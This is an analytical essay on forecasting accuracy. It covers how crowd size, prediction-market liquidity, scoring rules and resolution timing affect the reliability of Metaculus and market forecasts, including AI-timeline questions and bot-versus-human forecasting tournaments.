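Suppose each person's forecast misses the true chance by a random error of about 20 points. Suppose also that everyone has read the same misleading article, which adds another 10 points to every forecast. Averaging cancels only the random errors, so the plain mean of N forecasts has an expected Brier score that is worse than a perfect forecaster's by

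0.10² + 0.20²/N.

| Forecasters | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty from random error | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.00004 |
| Penalty including the shared error | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Going from 3 forecasters to 10 improves the score by 0.009, while going from 30 to 1,000 improves it by only 0.001. Metaculus needs more forecasters to get the same gains, because its recency weighting makes 100 forecasters equivalent to about 34.

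### Forecaster numbers and accuracy on Metaculus

Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, by the volunteer Charles Dillon, covers 626 resolved binary questions that lasted less than a year. It scores the Community Prediction a quarter of the way through each question to limit the effect of late news.

| Forecasters | 2–7 | 8–11 | 12–15 | 16–22 | 23–31 | 32–45 | 46–63 | 64–90 | 91–127 | 128–181 |
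|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.196 | 0.196 | 0.180 | 0.198 | 0.174 | 0.170 | 0.168 | 0.172 | 0.133 | 0.150 |

On average, each doubling of the crowd lowered the Brier score by 0.012. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.026 to an increase of 0.002, so it narrowly includes zero. Only 25 questions had fewer than 12 forecasters, which makes the left end of the table especially uncertain.

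The fitted line implies that going from 8 forecasters to 128 improves the score by 0.048. Canceling random errors can't produce a gain that large. With typical errors of 20 points, the formula gives a gain of about 0.005, and a gain of 0.048 would require typical errors of more than 60 points. Much of the slope probably comes from differences between the questions, since people may prefer to forecast on easier ones.

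To get around this, Rethink Priorities also followed the same questions as their crowds grew. On 163 questions, the average score was 0.236 with two forecasters, 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. On the 30 busiest questions, it fell from 0.198 with eight to 0.173 with 90. This comparison has a different problem, because the 32nd forecaster arrives later than the second and has seen more news. Rethink Priorities concludes that a forecast from 10 people deserves nearly as much confidence as one from 30.

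The same data provide a rough check on herding. If newcomers increasingly copied the median, the range containing the middle half of the forecasts should narrow as the crowd grows. It was 22 points wide with four forecasters and 21 points wide with 32. That is evidence against a growing share of copiers, though this test would not detect a constant share.

A follow-up study used individual forecasts, which the first one lacked. It took questions on which at least 150 people had forecast in the first quarter of the question's life. From each question's forecasters, it drew 5,000 random groups of 5, 10, 20 and other sizes, and computed the Community Prediction that each group would have produced. Because it compared groups on the same question, differences in difficulty between questions couldn't affect the result.

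Larger groups did better. Doubling a group from 100 to 200 people improved results by almost as large a percentage as doubling it from 10 to 20. The difference between lucky and unlucky groups shrank quickly as groups grew to about 30 people and changed little after that.

However, a small group drawn at random often misses the newest forecasts, so some of the apparent benefit of size comes from fresher information. On one question the larger groups did worse, because they were more likely to include recent forecasters who had moved in the wrong direction. The random groups were also drawn from existing forecasters, and someone who recruits more by posting a question on social media may get a different kind of crowd.

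### How many people forecast on AI questions

There is much less evidence for AI questions. In *exploring metaculus community predictions*, the correlation between the number of forecasters and the Brier score was −0.08 across 1,374 questions, so questions with more forecasters had slightly better scores. Across the 33 AI questions it was +0.07, but with so few questions, chance alone could easily produce anything between −0.35 and +0.35, so this is almost no evidence about AI questions. A 2019 tournament on AI questions also showed no link between the number of forecasters and accuracy.

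In October 2026, Metaculus listed 1,900 forecasters on its question about the first general AI system and 755 on the highest score that any system will reach on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 before 2027. Its questions about the world five years after AGI had far fewer, with 14 forecasters on deaths from infectious disease and 17 on world GDP per person counting digital humans. In June, Metaculus had nine forecasters on whether the top two AI labs' combined yearly revenue rate will exceed $1 trillion in 2030, and three on whether governments will nationalize any of several AI companies.

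When a question has only two or three forecasters, the Community Prediction is one person's forecast. With two, the newer forecaster holds 60% of the weight, so the median is that person's forecast. With three, nobody holds half the weight, so the median is the middle forecast. The nine people on the revenue question gave it a 70% chance. If their errors are independent and typically 20 points, the random error in an average with Metaculus's weights is about 8 points. That may be good enough, especially if the nine follow the industry closely, but the page doesn't show whether they do.

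Questions about dates and numbers attract the fewest forecasters. Rethink Priorities found that those from 2019 and 2020 had a median of 38 forecasters, compared with 75 for binary questions. In one sample of resolved AI questions, those from Metaculus's specialist AI site had a median of 12 predictions a quarter of the way through their run, compared with 39 for the other questions.

### What a headcount leaves out

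A large number of forecasters can also mislead. *exploring metaculus community predictions* reports averages of 104 forecasters and 200 predictions per AI question, or about 1.9 predictions per person, compared with 2.3 across all questions. Since some people update many times, most of the others must have forecast only once, even though the average AI question was due to stay open for 23 years.

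Between June and October 2026, the Community Prediction for the first general AI system moved from February 2033 to November 2030. The displayed number of forecasters was 1,900 both times, and the number of comments rose by only 16, to 670. About 44 new or updated forecasts are enough to substantially move a median of 1,900 people, so readers can't tell from the headcount whether a few dozen people or a thousand changed their minds.

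Some forecasters also help more than others. One analysis of Metaculus data recomputed the Community Prediction without each user in turn, and in more than 90% of cases the Brier score changed by 2% or less. The average contribution improved the aggregate slightly, but the average user made it slightly worse, because people who forecast on many questions tend to help and account for many of the contributions. A count of frequent forecasters who had updated in the past three months would probably be more informative than the total that Metaculus displays.

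### Money instead of people

In prediction markets, the equivalent of a question with few forecasters is a market with little trading. Wrong prices persist there because traders earn almost nothing by correcting them. If a trader can buy only $50 worth of shares before the price reaches the right level, the profit doesn't justify an hour of research.

*Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compares the two platforms on 64 binary questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. While the questions were open on both platforms, Metaculus's Community Prediction had a time-averaged Brier score of 0.084 and Manifold's price had 0.107. Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64. It also had far more forecasters, and some of the Manifold markets had gone stale.

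The number of forecasters alone doesn't easily explain the result, since the questions Manifold won were not noticeably the ones where it had the most forecasters. A Metaculus employee did the analysis, and the person who ran the bot picked questions by personal preference, many of them about the war in Ukraine. All 64 questions started on Metaculus, so they suited its users. A reader argued that traders on a busy market compete to act on news first, so the price can adjust within minutes, while Metaculus's median usually takes days. The comparison is therefore better evidence about quiet play-money markets than about markets in general.

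In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) compared the accuracy of prices on Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, with that of poll-based forecasts for the 2024 US elections. Kalshi supplied the trading data.

| Contests | Money traded on Kalshi | Kalshi's Brier score | FiveThirtyEight's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| National presidential race | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 |
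| 19 Senate races | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 |

The House district markets drew less than $10,000 each on average. Kalshi's price beat the model in only four of the 24 districts, and betting on the model's forecasts would have earned 58 cents per dollar staked.

These markets had opened only six days before the election. All 24 results came from that election, so one nationwide surprise could have affected many of them. Crane and Strumpf say that the sample is too small to tell a thin-market effect from a bad week. The national race is even weaker evidence, because it is a single event and the markets happened to lean towards the winner. The pattern fits the theory that accurate prices need money but doesn't prove it.

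### Money tied up for years

Long-dated markets have another problem, even when many people want to trade. A share pays out only when the market resolves, and until then the buyer can't earn interest on that money elsewhere.

A hypothetical contract pays $1 if an event with a true chance of 5% happens within five years, and cash earns 4% a year. A dollar that arrives in five years is worth 1/1.04⁵, or 82 cents, today. A well-informed trader should therefore pay at most 0.05 × 82 = 4.1 cents for a Yes share and at most 0.95 × 82 = 78 cents for a No share. Buying No at 78 cents is the same as selling Yes at 22 cents, so this trader has no reason to correct any Yes price between 4 and 22 cents.

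| Time until the contract pays | Buying Yes is worthwhile below | Betting on No is worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.0 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 1 year | 4.8 cents | 8.7 cents |
| 5 years | 4.1 cents | 22 cents |
| 10 years | 3.4 cents | 36 cents |

Now suppose a few enthusiasts believe the chance is 18% and would pay up to 15 cents for a Yes share. The informed traders believe the chance is 5%, but none of them will sell for less than 22 cents, so no trade takes place. Polymarket would show the midpoint of the two prices, 18.5%.

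The effect is strongest for unlikely events because betting against them ties up the most money per share. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) also gives an example with a mid-range price. A trader who values a 50-cent share at 60 cents expects a 20% gain whether the market resolves next week or in ten years. At 4% interest, cash earns 20% in just over four and a half years, so if the market takes longer than that to resolve, the trader does better holding cash than correcting the price.

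Real prices show the same effect over shorter periods. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) covers a $3.3 million market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. A 5.5% gain means a No share cost about 95 cents, which implies roughly a 5% chance of his return. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* describes a larger gap. In June of an election year, Polymarket gave Democrats a 6.5% chance of winning Kentucky when about 1% would have been right. Traders passed up a fairly safe return of 16% a year, apparently because they wanted cash for other bets. They may also have worried that the government would freeze the platform's assets.

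The price of a long shot can also move because of bets in another market. According to Gizmodo, the odds in a later market on Christ's return rose because a second market had opened on whether they would pass 5%, and people who had bet that they would were pushing them up.

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) describes such prices as discounted probabilities and expects the gap to shrink when traders' money can earn a return while they wait. Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open positions. If the rate matched the 4% on cash, the informed trader in the five-year example could buy No at close to 95 cents and still expect to earn as much as on cash. But the interest depends on the position's current market value, so a trader who pays $500 for shares that then fall to $250 earns interest on only $250. The interest also doesn't compensate for the risk that the platform fails. Manifold's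 play money can't earn interest in a savings account, but its traders still have to choose between a market that pays next month and one that pays in 2035.

### Calibration by subject and time to resolution

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to measure how calibration changes as a market nears its end. The study estimates a slope b by fitting

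log odds of the event = a + b × (log odds implied by the price).

When a is close to zero, the slope b works like the factor in extremizing. A slope of 1 means prices are well calibrated, a slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The table gives slopes for Kalshi.

| Subject | Under 1 hour left | 1–2 days left | 1 week to 1 month left | Over 1 month left |
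|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

In most subjects, prices are too close to 50 cents when the event is far away. With a slope of 1.83, a political contract that trades at 70 cents a week before it resolves corresponds to a chance of about 83%. The time value of money can't explain this gap, because 4% a year is less than a tenth of a percent over a week. Le suggests that committed traders on both sides of political questions may keep prices near 50 cents.

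More money didn't reliably help either. In Kalshi's political markets, the slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. The gap on Polymarket was smaller and could be due to chance.

The study doesn't cover AI, and its longest time-to-resolution category starts at one month, so it doesn't show how a market behaves five years before it resolves. It also leaves out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, where tied-up money matters most. About half of the variation between the slopes is noise, so small differences in the table mean little. The safest lesson for AI markets is that one correction factor won't suit every subject and time horizon.

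### Whether and when

A contract with a deadline combines a forecast of whether an event will happen with a forecast of how soon. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) separated the two using "deadline ladders", sets of Polymarket contracts on the same event with different deadlines. On 21 February 2026, for example, contracts on a US strike on Iran were priced at 20 cents for a deadline of 28 February, 63 cents for 31 March and 75 cents for 31 December. The strike came on 28 February.

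If those had been the only three contracts, traders would have given a strike a 75% chance of happening by the end of the year and, if it did, a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) of happening by 28 February. The log score splits in the same way. In base 2, log 0.20 = −2.32, which is the sum of log 0.75 = −0.42 for whether a strike would happen and log 0.27 = −1.90 for when, so most of the penalty was for getting the date wrong.

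Fan and colleagues applied this split to 338 ladders on geopolitical conflicts. Compared with simple reference forecasts, prices added 0.25 bits of information per ladder per day about whether an event would happen but only 0.04 about when, so timing accounted for about an eighth of the total. The true timing figure could be zero, because the ladders cover only 45 separate storylines. For 42 events, they took the first deadline priced at 50 cents or more as the market's expected date. One day before the event, that date was typically 18 days too late.

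The study also measured how far prices had moved towards 208 unscheduled events one day before the first news report. Contracts with more trading had not moved further, so these contracts, unlike the House district markets, gave no sign that volume improves a forecast.

Most of the best-known AI questions are about when something will happen. A single contract on whether a milestone will arrive by 2030 would trade at a low price whether traders expected the milestone in 2032 or doubted that it would ever arrive. Adding contracts with later deadlines could distinguish these two views, but the later contracts' prices are distorted most because traders' money is tied up for longer. In the table for a 5% event, the range of prices at which informed traders would not trade is about 4 cents wide when the contract pays in one year and 32 cents wide when it pays in ten.

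## Scores for individuals and scores for the crowd

Neither the number of forecasters nor the money behind a price shows how good the individual forecasters are. The aggregate's score doesn't show it either, because a crowd can do much better than its members.

### Why a crowd can beat its members

Suppose three people forecast 90%, 60% and 30% on a question that resolves Yes. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. The mean forecast is 60%, which scores 0.16. The gap of 0.06 equals the spread of the forecasts, meaning their average squared distance from the mean: (0.3² + 0² + 0.3²)/3 = 0.06.

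This works for any set of forecasts. Call the forecasts f, their mean m and the outcome o. Each person's error, f − o, is the sum of (f − m) and (m − o). When we square that sum and average over everyone, the cross term vanishes because the distances from the mean add up to zero. What remains is

(m − o)² = average of (f − o)² − average of (f − m)².

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. A forecaster who copies the crowd's mean therefore scores at least as well as the individual forecasters do on average.

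A crowd can score well because its members forecast well or because their errors differ. If all three people had said 60%, the mean would still have scored 0.16, but so would each of them. Someone who sees only the 0.16 can't tell these two crowds apart.

A crowd can be accurate even when every member scores badly. For example, 101 people might only ever say 0% or 100%, and each be right 60% of the time, independently of one another. Each would have an average Brier score of 0.40, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The mean of their forecasts would score about 0.16. Their median would be right about 98% of the time and score about 0.02. These people do know something, but none of them states sensible probabilities, so an employer who hired one of them because of the crowd's record would get a poor forecaster.

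An individual's record doesn't transfer to the crowd either. One excellent forecaster among a hundred average ones can move an unweighted median only slightly. Ten excellent forecasters who all rely on the same analysis will give almost identical forecasts, so their average will be barely better than any one forecast.

### What the Baseline and Peer scores reward

Metaculus's Baseline score compares a forecaster with chance. For a binary question it is

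100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast earns +100, and the worst one the site allows, 0.1% on something that happens, earns −897. Across all the scores on resolved questions up to November 2023, Metaculus reports an average of +13.

The Peer score compares a forecaster with the others on the question. It is 100 times the average difference between the forecaster's log score and each of the others'. Metaculus illustrates it with three forecasters, Alex, Bailey and Cory. If they make the three forecasts above, they score as follows.

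| Forecaster | Forecast | Baseline if Yes | Peer if Yes | Baseline if No | Peer if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 90% | +84.8 | +75.2 | −232.2 | −166.6 |
| Bailey | 60% | +26.3 | +14.4 | −32.2 | +41.3 |
| Cory | 30% | −73.7 | −89.6 | +48.5 | +125.3 |
| Sum | | | 0 | | 0 |

Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, because every point one person gains on another is a point the other loses. Bailey gets a positive Peer score whichever way the question resolves, just for being in the middle. The Community Prediction benefits in the same way. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), a Metaculus report on a forecasting tournament for AI systems, puts the Community Prediction's average Peer score at 14.8, high enough to rank in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016.

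Both scores also reward things other than judgment. The Baseline score depends heavily on which questions a person answers. Someone who knows the exact chance of every event can expect +81 on an event with a 97% chance but only +3 on one with a 60% chance, so a forecaster can raise their average by looking for near-certain questions.

The Peer score removes most of this advantage, but it depends on who else is forecasting. On the four-year question about an AI milestone, the right forecast after three years without the milestone was 16%. If the other forecasters have all left their forecasts at 50%, a newcomer who enters 16% can expect a Peer score of about +25 for the remaining time, just for noticing that the deadline is close.

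Frequent updating helps under either score. Suppose two people both say 50% when a question opens. Halfway through, news raises the chance to 90%, and the event happens on the last day. The person who updates to 90% at once earns a Baseline score of +42, and the one who never updates earns 0. The two may have equally good judgment and differ only in whether they kept following the news.

Early entry also affects a forecaster's score, because Metaculus scores the time before a person's first forecast as 0. A forecaster who would have earned +20 over a question's whole life earns only +10 if their forecast stood for half of that time (50% coverage). In a tournament, where prize money depends on the square of the total Peer score, halving the total cuts the prize to roughly a quarter.

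Rankings based on totals therefore measure participation as well as accuracy. *AI Forecasting in 2026* gives an example from the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest. A bot that Metaculus ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 human entrants, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, in the lower half. The ranks match because everyone who finished ahead of the bot had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Many of the 1,100 people below it may have been better forecasters who answered only a few.

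### Why foresight about early milestones earns little

When a question resolves early, Metaculus scores the remaining time as 0, a practice it calls score truncation. The robot dinner question lost a quarter of its scoring time this way, but a long AI question can lose nearly all of it.

Suppose a question asks whether an AI system will reach some milestone within ten years, and it does so after one. A forecaster who held 80% for that year earns 68/10, or about 7 points, and one who held 20% loses 132/10, or about 13 points. On a one-year question that ran its full term, the same two forecasts would have scored +68 and −132. Even someone who had said 99.9% from the first day would get only 10 points on the ten-year question.

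The effect is even larger on some well-known questions, such as the one about weakly general AI, which opened in 2020 and closes in 2200. If it resolved in 2030, ten of its 180 years would count, and the best possible Baseline score for a date question would shrink from +183 to about +10.

Truncation can also give different scores to two people who were right equally often. Suppose there are ten such ten-year questions. Five resolve Yes after a year, and the other five run the full ten years and resolve No. An optimist keeps a forecast of 80% on all of them, and a skeptic keeps 20%.

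| Average Baseline score | Optimist | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| With truncation | −63 | +27 |
| Averaged only over the time before resolution | −32 | −32 |

Each of them was on the right side of 50% on five questions. But the five No questions were open for a combined 50 years and the five Yes questions for a combined five, and truncation gives each year the same weight. Most of the optimist's loss comes from leaving forecasts at 80% as deadlines approached. That was a mistake, but it is weak evidence about who had the better view of AI when the questions opened.

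Metaculus still needs the rule to stop people from starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. A spot score avoids the problem by counting only the forecast at one moment, so the optimist's 80% would earn the full +68 however soon the milestone arrived. But it ignores any forecasts made after that moment.

### Separating skill from the questions

Forecasters rarely answer all the same questions, so one person may have a better score only because they chose easier ones. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020) look for a fairer measure in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*. Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site, compares each person's daily Brier score with the median of everyone's and counts missed days as 0.

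Schuler and colleagues found that this method treats late forecasts inconsistently. In their example, a question stays open for two days and resolves Yes. Two people say 75%, one on the first day and one on the second, and the early one rightly gets the better score. Two others say 25%, also one on each day. The early one gets the worse score, although the late one made the same mistake with more information. They propose a score that weights later errors more and treats a missing forecast as the worst possible one. That fixes the ranking but severely penalizes starting a day late. The person who said 75% on the second day now scores 0.90 on the 0-to-2 scale, worse than the 0.5 from saying 50% on both days.

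For measuring people instead of forecasts, Schuler and colleagues prefer item-response models, which psychologists use to estimate ability from tests with questions of unequal difficulty. In the earlier model that they build on, a person's typical forecast is

easiness of the question + (effect of time × days left) + (skill-utility × person's skill).

The result is on the probit scale, which turns probabilities into unbounded numbers. A 0 means the person gave 50% to what happened, 0.5 means 69% and 1 means 84%. "Skill-utility" is how much skill helps on a particular question. Schuler and colleagues expect it to be higher for industry sales than for the oil price, which is very hard for anyone to predict.

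Suppose a question has an easiness of 1, a time effect of −0.01 per day and a skill-utility of 0.5. An average forecaster (skill 0) gives the true answer 84% on the last day and 69% fifty days earlier. A forecaster with a skill of 1 already gives it 84% at that earlier point. The model therefore gives more credit for an early 84% than for a late one. It estimates these numbers together from everyone's forecasts, so it can compare people who answered different questions, provided the questions and people overlap enough.

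The earlier model used only one forecast per person per question. Schuler and colleagues extend it to include every update and to handle forecasts of exactly 0% and 100%. They report fitting the new version to 10,000 simulated observations, which shows that the software can estimate the model but not that the model finds better forecasters. The extension also overcounts reaffirmed forecasts, because someone who enters the same number ten times contributes ten observations despite making only one judgment.

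More fundamentally, the basic model assumes that each person has a single forecasting skill. If someone did well on a thousand election questions, it would predict that they would do well on AI questions too. Schuler and colleagues offer a version in which skill varies by question, but this leaves less evidence about each kind of skill, and few people have forecast many AI questions that have since resolved.

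*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, by a Metaculus employee, describes a method that needs no other forecasters. It compares a person's actual Brier score with the score they should expect if their probabilities were exactly right. Someone who says 90% on 20 questions should expect 0.09. If only 16 of the events happen, the actual score is 0.17, which is worse than their own forecasts implied. The comparison takes difficulty into account, but it mostly tests calibration. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time expects 0.25 and gets exactly 0.25.

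### How many questions a ranking needs

Even when everyone answers the same questions, it takes many questions to rank forecasters reliably. In the spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters answered nearly all of the same 99 questions. Metaculus picks these forecasters for their records on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. The best had an average Peer score of 25.3 (95% confidence interval 18.9 to 31.7), and the ninth had 20.6 (13.6 to 27.6). These intervals overlap so much that the order of the first nine could easily have been different.

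The Metaculus Cup has only about fifty questions. If scores there vary as much from question to question, a person's average would have a margin of error of about 9 points in either direction, roughly twice the gap between the first and ninth Pros. In a recent Cup, two people finished ahead of an AI system built by the company Preseen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes humans and AIs as statistically tied at this point because luck plays such a large part.

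Ranking by average makes the problem worse, because people who answered few questions have the noisiest averages and so fill both the top and bottom places. In the spring tournament, a bot called futuresearch forecast on only 51 of the 297 questions that counted. Its average would have put it in the top five, but it finished 41st because Metaculus ranks by total. Ranking by total makes it harder to place high by getting lucky on a few questions, but it also rewards forecasters for answering more of them.

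### Picking the best forecasters

If past scores identify skilled people, an aggregate of the best few might beat the whole crowd. This is hard to test because people chosen for their scores on a set of questions will look good on those same questions, whether or not they are skilled.

Suppose 100 forecasters are equally skilled and each has a true average Peer score of 0. If their measured averages have random errors of about 3 points, as the Pros' did over 99 questions, the ten highest scorers will average about +5. On the next 99 questions, those ten should average about 0.

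Testing many forecasters at once creates the same illusion. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares the forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices they had in front of them. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. If all of them were exactly as good as the price, a test that is wrong one time in twenty would still produce about 26 winners unless it was corrected for the number of tests. Among the forecasters with enough resolved market questions, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it after that correction. An AI system called Cassi and the median of a group of superforecasters came closest.

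A Metaculus employee rebuilt the Community Prediction from only the 5 to 30 best forecasters, ranking people by their reputation before each question opened so that its outcome couldn't affect who was chosen. These small groups almost always did worse than the full crowd. They did much better than random groups of the same size, so past performance did carry information, but not enough to make up for leaving out everyone else.

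A reader of that analysis pointed to research on 90 other datasets in which selected crowds did slightly better. That research measured absolute error, which isn't a proper score. Someone who believes 70% can expect an absolute error of 0.42 if they forecast 70% but only 0.30 if they forecast 100%, so the measure rewards exaggeration. The Metaculus test had a different weakness, because a small group's forecasts become outdated sooner than a large crowd's.

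### Ten bots against 274

Metaculus's tournaments for AI bots give a cleaner test because every bot forecasts in the same short window. In *FutureEval Spring Results*, questions opened one at a time for an hour and a half each. About a third of them also went to the ten Pros, who had three days for each. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts, so they could not copy them.

Metaculus chose the ten best bots using only the questions that the Pros did not get, and then scored the bot team and the Pro team on the shared questions. A top ten based on all the questions would have included two other bots, both of which did well on the shared ones. Each team's forecast on a binary question was the plain median of its members' forecasts.

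The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the Pros' probability for it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's average score in each comparison. The last column converts each average into a typical forecast.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | When the Pros gave 70% to what happened, the bots gave about |
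|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The summer result was almost a tie. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so either team could be somewhat better. The spring gap of 1.25 points was also too small to distinguish from luck. Given how much the scores varied between questions, confirming a gap of that size would have taken about 800 questions.

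A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, equivalent to giving 62% where the Pros gave 70%. In the spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well. Larger teams did worse, with scores levelling off at around 50 bots.

This is probably because weak bots outvote strong ones in a plain median. Suppose ten good bots correctly forecast 70%, but most of the others are unsure and forecast 50%. The median is then 50%, and its expected score against a forecast of 70% is about −8. Averaging helps when the added bots' errors offset one another, but these errors may offset less because many of the bots ran on similar models with similar searches. In the spring, Metaculus ran 65 of them with the same basic prompt.

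Human forecasters on Metaculus probably show the opposite result for two reasons. They differ less in skill than a group of bots that includes outdated models, so selecting the best forecasters helps less. A large human crowd also keeps adding new forecasts while a long question is open, an advantage that disappears when everyone forecasts within ninety minutes. The human result is the better guide for an AI question that stays open for ten years.

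Individual and team results also differed considerably in the spring tournament. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. The ten Pros had an average Peer score of 22.6, while the six bot-team members that ranked among the top twenty individuals averaged 18.0. Yet the teams finished only 1.25 points apart, so the bots must have gained more from being combined. The Pros could read one another's forecasts and comments, which probably left less disagreement for the median to cancel out. By the summer the Pros' individual lead had shrunk as well, and only four of them beat every bot.

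The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI systems with the median of superforecasters' forecasts. The median forecast of a skilled group is usually more accurate than most of its members, so an AI system that matches it would probably outperform the typical superforecaster.

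## Which AI questions are scored, and at what moment

All the scores so far come from questions with known answers, and most of Metaculus's AI questions stay open for a long time. In March 2023, 50 of the 199 questions in the site's "Artificial Intelligence" category had resolved (25%), compared with 44% of questions on all subjects. The AI questions with known answers are therefore mostly short-term ones.

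### Early answers come first

A question with a deadline can resolve Yes on any day, but it can usually resolve No only when the deadline passes. Until then, Yes answers are overrepresented among resolved questions.

Suppose Metaculus opens 100 questions on the same day, each about whether an AI milestone will arrive within ten years. Each milestone has a 50% chance of arriving in time, and its chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, is constant. After three years, about 19 milestones have arrived, and no question has resolved No.

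| | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved questions | 19 | 100 |
| Share that resolved Yes | 100% | 50% |
| Brier score of always saying 80% | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Brier score of always saying 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score of always saying 20% | 0.64 | 0.34 |

After three years, the optimist appears to be a much better forecaster than the skeptic. After ten years, the two have the same score, and a forecaster who said 50% throughout has a better one.

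In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact chance of each. This forecaster's probabilities looked too low at every checkpoint until the last deadline had passed. Lehmann then looked at 2,018 binary Metaculus questions that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 had later deadlines, but including them made Yes answers 1.47 percentage points more frequent at any given forecast. The effect is probably larger for AI questions, which tend to have later deadlines.

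Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline is still in the future. Metaculus adjusts its public track record for this bias, according to Lehmann, but analysts who download the resolved questions have to make the adjustment themselves. This removes some of the most interesting AI questions. The question about weakly general AI closes in 2200, so even if it resolved in 2028, a strictly filtered record would leave it out for more than 170 years. dschwarz and Aldred (2023) asked when a language model would improve on GPT-4's factual accuracy, with a closing date at the end of 2025. The question resolved in August 2024 with an answer of 13 May 2024, about six months before the crowd's median date. An analyst applying the filter that autumn would have had to drop it.

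Date questions allow a better solution because each forecast gives a probability for every date. An analyst can add up the crowd's probabilities that each question would resolve by today and compare the total with the number that have resolved.

### What had resolved by 2021

A volunteer researcher did a rough version of this in July 2021, using all 259 AI questions then on Metaculus. Seven of the 41 date questions had resolved, six of them before the crowd's median date and five before its 25th-percentile date. Taken alone, these results suggest that AI was progressing much faster than forecasters expected.

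The researcher then checked how many of the 41 questions the crowd had expected to resolve by that time.

| Crowd's chance that the question would resolve by then | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |

The crowd gave 11 questions a chance of 25% or more. If those forecasts had been right, between six and nine of the questions should have resolved, but only four had. The crowd therefore seems to have expected slightly too much progress, though the evidence is thin because commenters thought one of the unresolved questions should already have resolved. The 30 questions in the top row add almost no evidence, since the crowd could have expected anywhere from zero to seven of them to resolve.

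Numeric questions mostly avoid the problem because they resolve on a set date. Of the 16 that had resolved, eight showed faster or less safe AI development than expected and eight showed slower or safer development. But only two results fell inside the crowd's 50% range, and both were counts of papers published on a topic. If the ranges had been well calibrated, about eight results would have fallen inside them. If the questions were also independent, the chance of two or fewer doing so would have been about 0.2%.

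For binary questions, the researcher scored the Community Prediction a quarter of the way through each question's lifetime. On 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a deadline, the Brier score was 0.203, almost exactly the score expected if those forecasts were perfectly calibrated. But the forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and only 11 did.

The Brier score and the count can lead to different conclusions because the score doesn't show the direction of an error. Suppose a crowd gives 40% to each of ten events and three happen. If 40% had been the right probability for each event, the crowd's expected score would have been 0.24. Its actual score is 0.22, which is better, even though it overestimated the chances.

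If the median forecasts had been right and the questions independent, there would have been a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer developments happening. The researcher called this weak evidence of a bias towards expecting progress too soon. Some developments also failed to happen for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. In some cases nobody seemed to have tried, and in another a team met the technical requirements but didn't submit the work to a journal, which the question required.

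All of these binary questions lasted less than a year, and half lasted 77 days or less. The study gave every question the same weight, even though many, including ones from the specialist AI site, had few forecasters.

### Events that can happen on any day

The shortage of Yes answers also appears in newer data covering all subjects. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) compares Metaculus questions on scheduled events, such as elections, with questions on events that could happen at any time before a deadline. It includes only questions whose deadlines had passed, to avoid the bias towards early answers. When forecasters said 25%, scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and unscheduled ones 17.1% of the time.

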